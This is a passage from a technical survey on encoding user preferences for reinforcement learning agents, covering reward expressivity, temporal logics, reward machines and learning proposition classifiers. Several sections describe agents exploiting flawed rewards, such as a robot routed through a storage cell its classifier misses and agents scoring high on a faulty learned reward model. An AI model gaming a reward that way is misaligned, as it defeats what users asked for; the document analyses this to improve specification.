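Users often want several things at once. Skalse and Abate consider an agent with several reward functions, such as one for deliveries and one for staying out of storage, and a rule that ranks policies by their returns on each. They prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A designer can therefore combine the rewards into one only by trading them off with fixed weights. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rules such as "maximise deliveries while keeping the storage return above a threshold" or "judge a policy by whichever return is lower".

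The ladder task shows why a reward function can't always express a threshold. Suppose the user tolerates storage visits in at most half of all runs and otherwise wants the highest return. The planks route has a return of 0.38 and the storage route 0.51. A robot that tosses a coin between them averages 0.445 and stays within the limit, so the user ranks the coin toss first, the planks route second and the storage route last. But under any single reward, the expected return of the coin toss is halfway between the returns of the two routes, so it can't be higher than both. This ranking breaks the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show with their own example that such limits can also break continuity, a failure that matters most when one preference has absolute priority over another.

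Caution about risk is also hard to express as a reward function. A 50% chance of a return of 11, and otherwise 0, has an expected value of 5.5, but a cautious user might prefer a certain return of 5. Economists often model this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to each outcome. The certain 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can produce a return that is always the square root of the old one. This is because if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same way, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, so the agent's attitude to gambles is the same under both.

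"All conceivable runs" includes runs that the environment cannot produce. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, a new reward can transform the return in any way. They consider such solutions impractical because the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would stop working in a different one.

Skalse and Abate also describe *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must keep a way back but does not have to use it. In a known environment, the designer can penalise every state with no way back. Other environments may have different dead ends, and they prove that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on the environment. This is a more serious version of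 the two-environment problem, because users have good reason to state wishes this way. An agent that avoids risky states as well as unsafe ones is less likely to come to harm if its simulator was slightly wrong.

### Adding memory to the state

The main reply to all these results is that they treat the state as fixed. A designer who controls the state's contents can add the missing history, such as the flag for an earlier storage visit in the previous section. For the robot that circles an obstacle, the designer only has to add the direction of its last step and reward it for continuing that way. For the two-room robot, the designer only has to add the chore it did in room 0. The reward in room 1 is then 1 for the other chore and 0 for the same one, so both wanted arrangements earn more than the unwanted ones. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the two-state example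 in 2022 by using a richer state.

Abel and colleagues anticipated the objection and chose to study Markov rewards on a given state because a reward that depends on the entire history is hard to learn from. A robot with seven actions has about 8 × 10¹⁶ possible action sequences of length 20, and it will never try most of them. The memory is useful only if it briefly summarizes the parts of the history that matter for the preference.

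Researchers have long had ways to build such summaries. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that automatically converts a decision process with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent MDP. Reward machines, which the next section explains, do this with a small automaton. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the automaton as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

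For preferences about risk, the useful summary of the agent's history is a running total of past rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the user cares mostly about predictability, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if its state includes the first reward.

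*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general method. The method adds the accumulated reward, called *stock*, to the state and rescales it at each step to account for discounting. Policies that depend only on the state and the stock can then be optimal for many objectives that previously required the full history, including keeping the total reward near a target and improving the average of the worst outcomes. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could finish with various scores that the researchers specified in advance.

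Some preferences cannot be written as a reward function even if the reward can depend on history. The utility construction of Bowling and colleagues guarantees a history-dependent reward only for preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. The square-root user's preferences satisfy them, so remembering past rewards is enough. The Allais pattern, cyclic preferences and incomplete preferences each violate at least one. Memory also cannot capture the limit on storage visits, because the limit applies to the share of runs that enter storage, and the history of one run contains no information about the others. It doesn't help with modal tasks in an unknown environment either, because a record of where the robot has been does not show whether it could get back.

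An agent can still learn some of these preferences if the designer gives up the single reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* replaces it with a number for each pair of outcomes and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Under standard technical conditions, such a policy exists even when the preferences are cyclic. It needs no memory, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, as it can for an ordinary MDP. Skalse and Abate also point to specialised algorithms for limits, risk and some modal tasks.

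Richer languages than reward functions have their own limits. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective while keeping the agent's states fixed. They found that reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express an objective that the other two cannot. A few very general languages can express everything that the languages ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise objectives written in them in general.

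## How is a preference written in logic and taught to an agent?

The user writes the preference as a formula about the whole run, and a program converts the formula into a small automaton. The automaton gives the agent the memory it needs and determines when the agent receives a reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent using that reward.

### Formulas about whole runs

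*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and a few operators about time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Suppose `storage` means that the robot is in the storage area, `delivered` that the ladder is at the target, and `charger` that the robot is at a charging point. The operators then work like this:

| Formula | Read as | True at a step if |
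|---|---|---|
| X `charger` | next | the robot is at the charger one step later |
| F `delivered` | eventually | the ladder is at the target now or at some later step |
| G ¬`storage` | always | the robot is outside storage now and at every later step |
| ¬`delivered` U `charger` | until | the robot is at the charger now or later, and at no step before that is the ladder at the target |

"Until" is stricter than in everyday English, because the event named after it has to happen. It also defines two of the other operators. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p".

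The ladder user wants the robot never to be in storage and eventually to deliver:

G ¬`storage` ∧ F `delivered`

The left half is the preference and the right half is the goal, so an observer can still check them separately.

Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, but most training runs do end. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from LTLf, a version for finite runs, as many researchers do. On a finite run, F `delivered` is false if the run stops before the ladder arrives. Other formulas change meaning more. On an endless run, G F `charger` means that the robot keeps coming back to the charger. On a finite run, it only means that the robot is at the charger on the last step, because that one visit satisfies F `charger` at every earlier step too. Someone who wants a robot to patrol needs the version for endless runs, or a formula with deadlines.

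The wish to visit the charging point before delivering requires a memory of past visits. One way to write it is

(¬`delivered` U `charger`) ∧ F `delivered`

A robot that delivers the ladder first and charges afterwards violates the formula with "until" but satisfies the simpler formula F (`charger` ∧ F `delivered`), because `delivered` stays true once the ladder is at the target.

### From the formula to a trained robot

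An *automaton* has a finite number of states and reads a run one step at a time. At each step it takes in the set of propositions that are true and moves to its next state. Existing software can build it from the formula, and Olivieri and colleagues use a library called LTLf2DFA. The ladder formula needs three automaton states:

| Automaton state | Next state if the robot is in storage | Next state if it is outside and the ladder is not at the target | Next state if it is outside and the ladder is at the target |
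|---|---|---|---|
| working (start) | violated | working | delivered |
| delivered (accepting) | violated | delivered | delivered |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state when the run ends. On the 20-step planks route from the first section, the automaton stays in *working* until the last step and then moves to *delivered*. On the storage route it moves to *violated* as soon as the robot enters storage, and the delivery on step 14 makes no difference.

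A *reward machine*, introduced by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues in 2018, is an automaton with rewards attached to its transitions. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) attaches a reward of 1 to the transitions that satisfy the formula and 0 to all others. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a version that gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. If the run continues after the delivery, a robot rewarded only once can then walk into storage without losing any reward, while a robot rewarded at every step would lose its future rewards. In the ladder task, the designer can avoid the problem by ending the run on delivery.

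The reward now depends on the automaton's state, which the robot's own state does not include. The states of the *product MDP* are therefore pairs (s, u), where s is a state of the original task and u is a state of the automaton. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with the original probability T(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from u to u′ when it reads the propositions true in s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the Markov property holds again.

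By a rough count, the ladder robot has 784 states, from 49 cells, four directions and four options for what it carries (nothing, planks, the broken ladder or a finished ladder). The product has 3 × 784 = 2,352 states, so with seven actions, the Q-learning table grows from 5,488 entries to 16,464. If the run ends at *delivered*, the robot never acts there. The designer can also end the run at a violation, since no reward can follow one. That leaves only the 784 pairs with *working*, so the automaton doesn't enlarge the table in this case.

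Q-learning then runs as before, with Q((s, u), a) in place of Q(s, a). With γ = 0.95, the planks route has a return of 0.38 and the storage route a return of 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, because when outcomes are random, discounting can favour a fast policy over one more likely to satisfy the formula.

The formula turns the user's preference into a strict requirement. On a map without planks, every policy has a return of 0, so the robot has no reason to deliver anything. If the user would rather have a ladder from storage than no ladder, the automaton needs a fourth state, *delivered after a violation*, with a smaller reward w. The planks route is still better if 0.51w is less than 0.38, so w must be below 0.95⁶, or about 0.735. This limit depends on the discount factor and the six-step difference between the routes, so it can't be derived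 from the formula alone.

### Flags are small automata

PRESCA, the method of Soni and colleagues, handles a wish such as "preferably visit storage" by adding a flag to the state. This flag is the automaton for F `storage`:

| Automaton state | Next state if the robot is in storage | Next state if it is outside |
|---|---|---|
| not visited (start) | visited | not visited |
| visited (accepting) | visited | visited |

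The agent receives the first-visit reward only when a flag changes from *not visited* to *visited*. Adding this flag to the state gives the product MDP, which has 2 × 784 = 1,568 states.

The charging formula needs four automaton states: *not charged*, *charged*, *delivered after charging* and *delivered too early*. The robot acts only in the first two, so the table doubles in size. The automaton state provides the memory that was missing. A robot in a given cell with a finished ladder should head for the charger if the state is *not charged* and for the target if it is *charged*.

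A designer could invent such flags by hand, and for one or two wishes this is probably as easy as automatic conversion. Automatic conversion helps more when several conditions interact, but the automaton can then become large. If the robot has to visit ten places in any order, the automaton needs a state for each possible set of places already visited, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the order is fixed, 11 states are enough. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, warn that automata made from formulas are typically large and can obscure what the original formula meant.

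### When the reward comes too rarely

If a reward machine gives a reward only when the agent satisfies the whole formula, an untrained agent has as little to learn from as it does with the reward of 1 for delivering the ladder.

One remedy is to learn about every automaton state from each real step. The training program has the full automaton, so it can compute the reward and next automaton state that the same step would have produced from any other automaton state. For example, if a robot that has not charged drops the ladder at the target, it earns nothing, but a charged robot would have earned 1 for the same action in the same place. The program can update the table entries for both cases from this one step.

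Olivieri and colleagues combine this technique with hindsight experience replay, which treats the state a failed run reached as if it had been the goal. They tested the combination on four car-parking tasks of increasing difficulty, with 20 training runs per method. It was the best or close to the best on every task, and on one of the hardest it was the only method that learned a successful policy. The baseline, plain training on the product MDP, performed poorly on most tasks.

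Another remedy is to reward intermediate progress. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained agents to pick up a key and then open a door, on square grids from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. They compared plain PPO with PPO that also used a reward machine with three states (no key, key, door open), training five agents of each kind per grid size. On the 12 × 12 grid, agents took an average of 27 steps with the reward machine and 926 without it.

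The averages hide an all-or-nothing pattern. An agent that fails receives a reward of 0 and one that succeeds receives nearly 1, so the reported means and standard deviations reveal how many of the five agents learned the task:

| Grid size | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| With reward machine | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

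The machine made training much more reliable. The evidence that its advantage grows with the size of the grid is weaker, because plain PPO did as badly on the smallest grid as on the largest, and there were only five agents per size. The machine both showed the agent which stage it had reached and attached rewards to the stages, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two helped.

### Distances and deadlines

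In LTL, a proposition is either true or false, so for a robot that should stay at least one metre from people, a distance of 1.01 metres is as good as three metres, and 0.99 metres is as bad as a collision. *Signal temporal logic*, or STL, uses inequalities between measured quantities instead of propositions, and its operators can carry time limits.

The wish to stay one metre away becomes G (distance ≥ 1). STL assigns this formula a degree of satisfaction, called *robustness*, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it does not. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give the standard rules:

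- The robustness of "distance ≥ 1" at one moment is the distance minus 1.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" takes the largest.

If the robot's distances are 2.5, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.8 metres, the margins are 1.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, and the robustness is 0.2. The robot would still have complied if every distance had been 0.2 metres shorter. If one distance had been 0.7 metres, the robustness would have been −0.3.

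A time limit can make the rule less strict. Under the formula G (distance < 1 → F₍₀,₂₎ distance ≥ 1), the robot has two seconds to back away when somebody steps towards it. The arrow means "if … then" and the subscript means "within two seconds". Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use a similar formula for tailgating in a driving simulator. It is true if a car ahead has been too close for ten steps in a row, so a short lapse while changing lanes does not count.

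Robustness has drawbacks as a measure. The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes as close as 0.7 metres once gets the same −0.3 as a robot that stays at 0.7 metres for the whole run. When a formula combines a distance with a speed, "and" compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units. A designer can rescale the quantities, but then has to decide how many centimetres should count the same as one kilometre per hour.

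Robustness also makes a poor reward. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that an agent can raise its average robustness by doing very well on some runs while often violating the formula. For example, a policy with a robustness of 1.5 on half its runs and −0.5 on the other half averages 0.5, so it scores higher than a policy that satisfies the formula on every run with a robustness of 0.1.

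The other difficulty is memory. To compute the robustness of an "always" formula, the agent has to remember the smallest margin so far. If the formula has time limits, the agent also has to track how long ago each one started, and several may be running at once. Earlier methods either gave the agent a long record of past states or allowed only simple formulas.

Bozkurt and colleagues built a reward machine that keeps a list of clocks. Suppose a robot has to reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new clock. The robot meets the obligation tied to that clock if it returns in time and permanently fails it if it returns late.

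The machine also accounts for margins by treating each measurement as slightly uncertain. In the paper's example, the robot is at position 3.1, just inside the region, which the machine treats as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of the 40% goes to a new clock and the other half stays in the main, accepting state, which then holds 80% of the total weight. The robot receives 0.08 instead of the full reward of 0.1, so it has a reason to move further in.

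The tests used five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In each task, a position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the position to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to either target region. The comparison agents used robustness as their reward. Some saw the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and others used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember.

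Without the deadline, the agents with the reward machine quickly learned to satisfy the formula on every run and did better than the comparison agents in four of the five tasks. With the deadline, the comparison agents did much worse, while the agents with the reward machine were optimal or nearly so. Since the agents differed in both reward and memory, the results don't show how much each contributed. A variant that ignored margins satisfied the formula about as often but with less room to spare, so the margins seem useful mainly for keeping the agent away from the limits.

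The drawback is that the list can keep growing, because every open deadline may need its own entry. Bozkurt and colleagues capped the list at 50 entries. When it is full, the machine discards new entries and counts them as failures, which could make a formula with many simultaneous deadlines impossible to learn.

### Arithmetic inside the formula

In LTL, someone has to program each proposition. Olivieri and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that has to find a particular box. The robot must be within a distance r of the box, and the box must have the identifier H123 and weigh less than 10. In LTL this condition would be a single proposition such as `at_right_box`, and a programmer would have to write code to calculate the distance and look up the weight.

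Their first-order extension of LTLf puts the condition into the formula itself:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

At each step, a general-purpose program called an SMT solver checks whether the current values satisfy the condition. The rest of the pipeline stays the same. The system replaces each condition with a letter, converts the resulting LTLf formula into an automaton and builds the product MDP. A parking task, for instance, can require a car to stay within a range of x values while it reaches a circle around point A and then one around point B. The user can change the task by editing the formula or the coordinates, without writing new code.

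The full language is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every formula whether some run could satisfy it. Olivieri and colleagues avoid one source of this problem by leaving out the operators that refer to a variable's value at the next step. Without them, a user cannot write "the speed never rises by more than 2 in one step" unless the state includes the previous speed. The underlying arithmetic must also be decidable, and a suitable solver must exist.

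The extension also requires the agent's state to contain variables such as x and weight. A robot that sees only camera images could not use it without first learning what the user's words refer to.

### Formulas the agent has not seen in training

The pipeline described so far trains one policy for each formula, so the second ladder user, who wants the robot to leave the planks alone, would have to wait for another round of training.

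In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) train a single policy that can follow new formulas immediately. They break each formula into *reach-avoid subgoals*, each with something to reach and things to avoid on the way. The ladder formula has one subgoal, which is to reach `delivered` while avoiding `storage`. The charging formula has two, first to reach `charger` while avoiding `delivered`, and then to reach `delivered`.

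During training, the agent practises randomly chosen subgoals and never sees a complete formula. At test time, the system works as follows:

1. It converts the new formula into a Büchi automaton, the kind used for endless runs, which accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often.
2. It searches the automaton for paths that lead to acceptance. The next transition on such a path gives something to reach, and transitions that leave all such paths give things to avoid.
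3. It estimates from training how quickly and how safely the agent can achieve each available subgoal, and picks the one with the best trade-off.
4. The policy pursues that subgoal until the automaton changes state, and then the system picks another. If the agent takes too long, the system tries an alternative.

Guo and colleagues treat the things to avoid as a hard constraint, because a single violation of ¬a U b makes the formula impossible to satisfy. The agent learns a separate estimate of the worst future violation. Training maximises reward subject to staying safe when a safe route exists, and otherwise minimises the violation.

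They also simplify the agent's observations. In one test environment, a robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour of zone. The system gives the policy only two sets of readings, one for the zone to reach and one that combines all the zones to avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then give the policy the same form of input, so practice on one helps with the other. This requires sensors that work the same way for every proposition.

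The tests used 16 formulas, eight on a grid of letters and eight in the coloured zones. The table compares the method with two earlier ones. DeepLTL trains a policy on whole sequences of subgoals, and RAD-embeddings gives the policy a numerical summary of the entire automaton. Each cell gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, then the share that violated it. The remaining runs timed out.

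| Formulas | One subgoal at a time | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, simpler | 98%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 4% |
| Letters, more complex | 95%, 0% | 76%, 1% | 82%, 7% |
| Zones, simpler | 99%, 1% | 91%, 4% | 94%, 4% |
| Zones, more complex | 98%, 1% | 87%, 3% | 70%, 0% |

Each number is an average over four formulas, with five trained agents and 100 runs per agent. The earlier methods did worse on the longer formulas, probably because these differed more from what they had seen in training. The new method handles only one subgoal at a time, however long the formula is.

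The difference in violations was larger on endless tasks. One formula required the robot to keep visiting blue and green zones forever without touching yellow or magenta. In runs ten times as long as those in training, the new method violated the formula in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL.

Choosing one subgoal at a time can make the agent slower. On the simpler zone formulas, the new method needed about 255 steps and DeepLTL about 220, perhaps because DeepLTL can plan its route with later subgoals in mind. A short-sighted choice can also lead to failure. If the nearest charger were behind a one-way door, the robot might go there and then be unable to deliver the ladder. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss solutions in this way. They tested it only on navigation, and the formulas were new combinations of propositions that the system could already recognise.

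Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead train an agent to learn one skill for each proposition, such as reaching a button or reaching a cylinder, and to combine the skills without further training. Each skill is a table or network of values that also depend on which outcome the agent reaches. The agent takes the smaller of two skills' values for each action to achieve both propositions, and the larger to achieve either one.

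This saves a lot of training, because three propositions already allow 2⁸ = 256 different Boolean conditions. The method also handles preferences about the route. An agent that has learned only "go to the button" may cross a blue region on the way, so it can't reuse that skill for "go to the button and never enter blue". Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have each skill track which propositions have changed during the run, so the agent can tell whether it reached the button without entering blue.

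### The formula still becomes a reward

In all these methods, the agent learns from numbers. The formula determines which runs count as successful, but someone still has to decide how much each full or partial success is worth.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues show how these choices can lead agents to learn a poor policy. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right, where it should stay. The reward machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had been to A, and 10 per step in B. Going to B was the best policy, but some of the ten trained agents stayed on the left and collected 2 per step, for a total reward of about 800. The researchers then added a formula that detects when the cart stays on the left for 300 steps and ends the run. With this formula, all ten agents reached about 3,000.

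Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, try to avoid choosing rewards by using the automaton only to rank runs. For each run, the system counts how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order and measures the distance to the next one. It calculates

score = wₛ × (subgoals completed) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal)

with wₛ much larger than w_d. With weights of 100 and 1, a run that completes two subgoals and ends six cells from the third scores 194. A run that completes one subgoal and ends right next to the second scores 99. The system prefers the first run and trains a reward model on many such comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues did with human answers. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards. In one version the reward model stays fixed, and in another the system keeps updating it with new runs.

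Alinejad and colleagues tested this on six tasks in which the agent had to do things in a certain order, such as fetching a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon. They compared reward earned per step of training. On two of the four grid tasks, the updated version did best after enough training, and on the other two, both versions were competitive. Both versions also beat all the alternatives, including a standard reward machine, on a simulated warehouse task and a task with hilly terrain.

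The designer still has to choose weights and a measure of distance for the score, but does so at an earlier stage, where the numbers matter less because they only have to put the runs in the right order. A more serious limitation for preferences is that the score has no term for things to avoid. If the ladder robot's only subgoal were delivery, a completed run through storage would score the same as one that went around it. The designer would have to add a penalty or a subgoal to distinguish them.

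Adalat and Belardinelli compared the original, handwritten rewards for 12 standard tasks with two kinds of reward from formulas, one using true-or-false formulas and the other using a graded version of LTLf. In the graded version, each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. For example, `balanced` is 1 when a pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts to 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). As in STL, "and" takes the smaller value. Once the agent breaks a safety formula, its reward stays at zero or at a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

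The table gives average task completion during training for six of the tasks, with the best result in bold:

| Task | Hand-written reward | True-or-false formula | Graded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | **99.1%** | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | **74.4%** | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | **71.2%** | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt | **61.0%** | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | **42.3%** |
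| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | **62.2%** | 59.0% |

The graded formula beat the true-or-false one on 11 of the 12 tasks, by a very large margin on Acrobot. But the hand-written reward was best on nine tasks, partly because some hand-written rewards used information that the formulas did not have. The comparison may somewhat favour the graded formulas, because on at least one task completion was measured by averaging the same graded propositions that the formula used.

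These results give little reason to expect that a formula will train an agent better than a good hand-written reward, but a formula has other advantages. The user can state a wish that depends on the past without working out what the agent has to remember, since the automaton supplies that memory. The same formula applies to every map on which the system can recognise its propositions. It can also serve as a test of the trained agent, whatever rewards the designer used in training. For example, the cart that stayed on the left plainly fails the formula "reach A, then B", while its return of 800 means little to someone who doesn't know how the designer set the rewards.

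## What if the agent does not know the user's words?

Someone first has to teach the agent what the words refer to. For the ladder robot, this means training the classifier that the automaton uses to determine when `storage` is true. If the classifier mislabels some states, the agent learns to follow a different rule from the one the user stated.

### From a known concept to a new one

The simplest way to train a classifier for `storage` is to show the user random images of the grid and ask whether the robot is in the storage area. Most of the answers will be no. If storage took up four of the 49 cells and the robot was equally likely to be in any of them, the user would have to label about 1,225 images to find 100 positive examples.

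Soni and colleagues designed PRESCA to reduce this work by starting from a concept it already knows. Suppose it can recognise when the robot is holding the broken ladder. The user tells it that the robot must be in storage to pick that ladder up. The system then works as follows:

1. The robot acts at random until `has_broken_ladder` changes from false to true. The robot must have been in storage just before the change, so the system saves that state as a positive example. It collects 40 of these "seeds" without asking the user anything.
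2. It takes short random walks from the seeds and asks the user to label the states along the way. A robot in storage will usually still be there a few steps later, so many of these states are positive too. The system stops when it has 100 positive examples.
3. It asks about randomly chosen states until it has 200 negative examples. This is quick because most states are outside storage.
4. It trains a neural network to classify images using these labels.
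5. It trains the robot with Q-learning and subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the robot visits a state that the network classifies as storage.

The trained robot delivered the ladder on all ten maps and never entered storage. The user had to answer 303 questions, mostly because the researchers had set the system to collect 300 labels. The system wasted very few questions, but the researchers did not compare its questions with random ones, and the result doesn't show whether fewer labels would have been enough.

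The user has to know which concepts are preconditions for others. If the designers already have a symbolic model of the task, a program can work out the preconditions instead.

### When the link is indirect

The system may only know a concept that is less directly related to the one the user means. If it recognises a finished ladder but not a broken one, it has to learn `has_broken_ladder` first and then use that to learn `storage`. A finished ladder is also less clear evidence, because the robot may have crafted it from planks. The system therefore has to ask the user about each possible seed.

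The classifier for an intermediate concept only has to be good enough to find some seeds for the next one. To reduce labelling, PRESCA asks the user to draw a box around the concept in 15 images per intermediate concept. It then searches a large set of unlabelled images for similar patches. For each boxed patch, it treats the 5% of images with the closest match as positive examples and the 75% with the weakest match as negative examples.

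Some of these automatic labels are wrong, so the system tracks how often the resulting classifier leads to a useful seed. If that rate drops, the system asks more questions to train a better classifier.

| Known concept | Causal links to `storage` | Labels | Patches | Labels if the user draws no patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot has the broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | not applicable |
| Robot has a finished ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
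| Ladder is at the target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In every case, the robot reached the goal and respected the preference on all ten maps. Each patch saved about ten yes-or-no answers. Drawing a box takes longer than answering yes or no, so each patch probably saves the user less time than ten answers would take.

The user in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake and drew every box exactly around the robot. A person who got 2% of 300 answers wrong would add six false labels, and the experiments don't show how much harm that would do. They also covered only one target concept on one small grid. In a large storage area, the short walks might rarely get far from where the robot picks up the ladder, so the classifier would get few examples from the other end of the area.

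### One missed cell

Even a small error in the classifier can defeat the preference. Suppose it recognises every storage cell except one at the edge of the area, where the broken ladder lies. The robot earns the rewards of the ladder study, including the extra 2 for the broken ladder, and loses 2 for each state classified as storage. On the storage route, the robot is in that cell for four states, because it arrives, picks up the ladder and turns twice to face the way out. Without discounting, the two routes from the first section have these returns:

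| Route | Classifier is correct | Classifier misses the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Planks, 20 steps | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Storage, 14 steps | −5.063 | 2.937 |

The classifier labels 48 of the 49 cells (98%) correctly, but the optimal policy enters storage on every run. Training optimizes for the highest return, and here the policy with the highest return goes through the one cell where the penalty is missing. Removing the extra 2 would not help, because the storage route would still be shorter.

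The same error would do no harm in a cell that the robot has no reason to visit, so a classifier's accuracy on random states is a poor guide to whether the robot will respect the preference. It is more useful to check the classifier against new labels from the user for the states that the trained robot visits. If a tester used the same classifier to judge the robot, the robot would appear to comply perfectly.

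The classifier can also make the opposite error and mistake a cell in the only corridor for storage. The robot then has to lose 2 to earn 1 for the delivery, so it may learn not to deliver at all.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which agents exploited a faulty reward model. One of the paper's comparison systems learned to predict the rewards for whole tasks from recorded runs of a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on these predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward under the true definition of the task.

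### Learning words from labelled runs

Li and colleagues propose a method that learns each proposition separately. The method trains a classifier on runs in which every state has labels for all the propositions, and a reward machine then combines the propositions into tasks. From the same data, the system also learns to estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition true, which gives the agent some guidance before it has completed anything.

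The tests used an eight-by-eight grid with coloured triangles and circles. In one task, the agent had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order without touching a triangle. It received 1 for success and −1 for a violation. Agents trained with this method averaged 1.00, compared with −0.84 for the random runs in the training data. Without the estimates of progress, the average was 0.23.

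Agents controlling the robot arm learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no training run had involved deliberately handling more than one. They were less reliable at finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, scoring 0.61 out of 1 on average.

Once the system has learned the propositions, a user can combine them in new formulas without providing more labels. Learning them takes a lot of data, though. The grid data had 5,000 runs of 100 steps, or about half a million labelled states. The researchers had built the environment, so they used a program to read the labels from it. For the robot arm, they steered the arm by hand through 350 runs. PRESCA needs far fewer labels because it learns only the word that the current user needs.

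### Learning words from rewards

The agent may be able to learn the words without labels if its rewards depend on them. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) describes an agent that is given the automaton for "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order" but can't recognise any of the three. A network estimates which symbol each image shows. The system runs the automaton on these estimates to predict the rewards, then adjusts the network so that the predictions match the rewards the agent received.

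In tests on a small grid, these agents learned almost as well as agents that had the correct grounding from the start, and they generally did much better than agents that had a memory but no formula. However, the rewards had to increase as the agent made progress, because a single reward at the end gave the network too little information to tell the symbols apart.

Some mistakes cannot be detected from rewards. If the network confuses the pickaxe with the door, it still predicts every reward correctly, because the two are interchangeable in the task. The confusion is harmless there, but the agent would fail if a user later asked it to visit the pickaxe before the door. Umili and colleagues call such errors *reasoning shortcuts* and wrote an algorithm that finds those no amount of data could remove. With five symbols, there are 3,125 ways to match the network's symbols to the real ones. On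 average, about 27 of these fitted the simpler tasks equally well, and about six fitted tasks that also had things to avoid.

For a user's preference, the main difficulty is getting the rewards. If the environment already penalises the robot for entering storage, someone has built a storage detector. Otherwise the user has to react to the robot's behaviour, for example by rejecting a run after watching it. Suppose the robot picked up the broken ladder in every rejected run. The network could then learn that `storage` means "holding the broken ladder", which fits the user's reactions as well as the correct meaning does. A robot that took a shortcut through storage while carrying planks would count as compliant.

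Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, drop the formula as well and learn both the symbols and the automaton from rewards. Their agents generally did better than agents with a recurrent network, especially on tasks with things to avoid. They suggest this is because each violation immediately produces a clear negative reward. The designer still has to choose the number of symbols, and the experiments used the correct number. The user doesn't have to explain any words, but the learned symbols have no names, so someone would have to work out what each one responds to before a user could state a new preference with it.

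### Starting from a language model's definition

A language model can already give the general meaning of many words, but the details can depend on the environment. In the video game Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder, whereas in the underwater game Seaquest, a player can be left of a diver at any depth.

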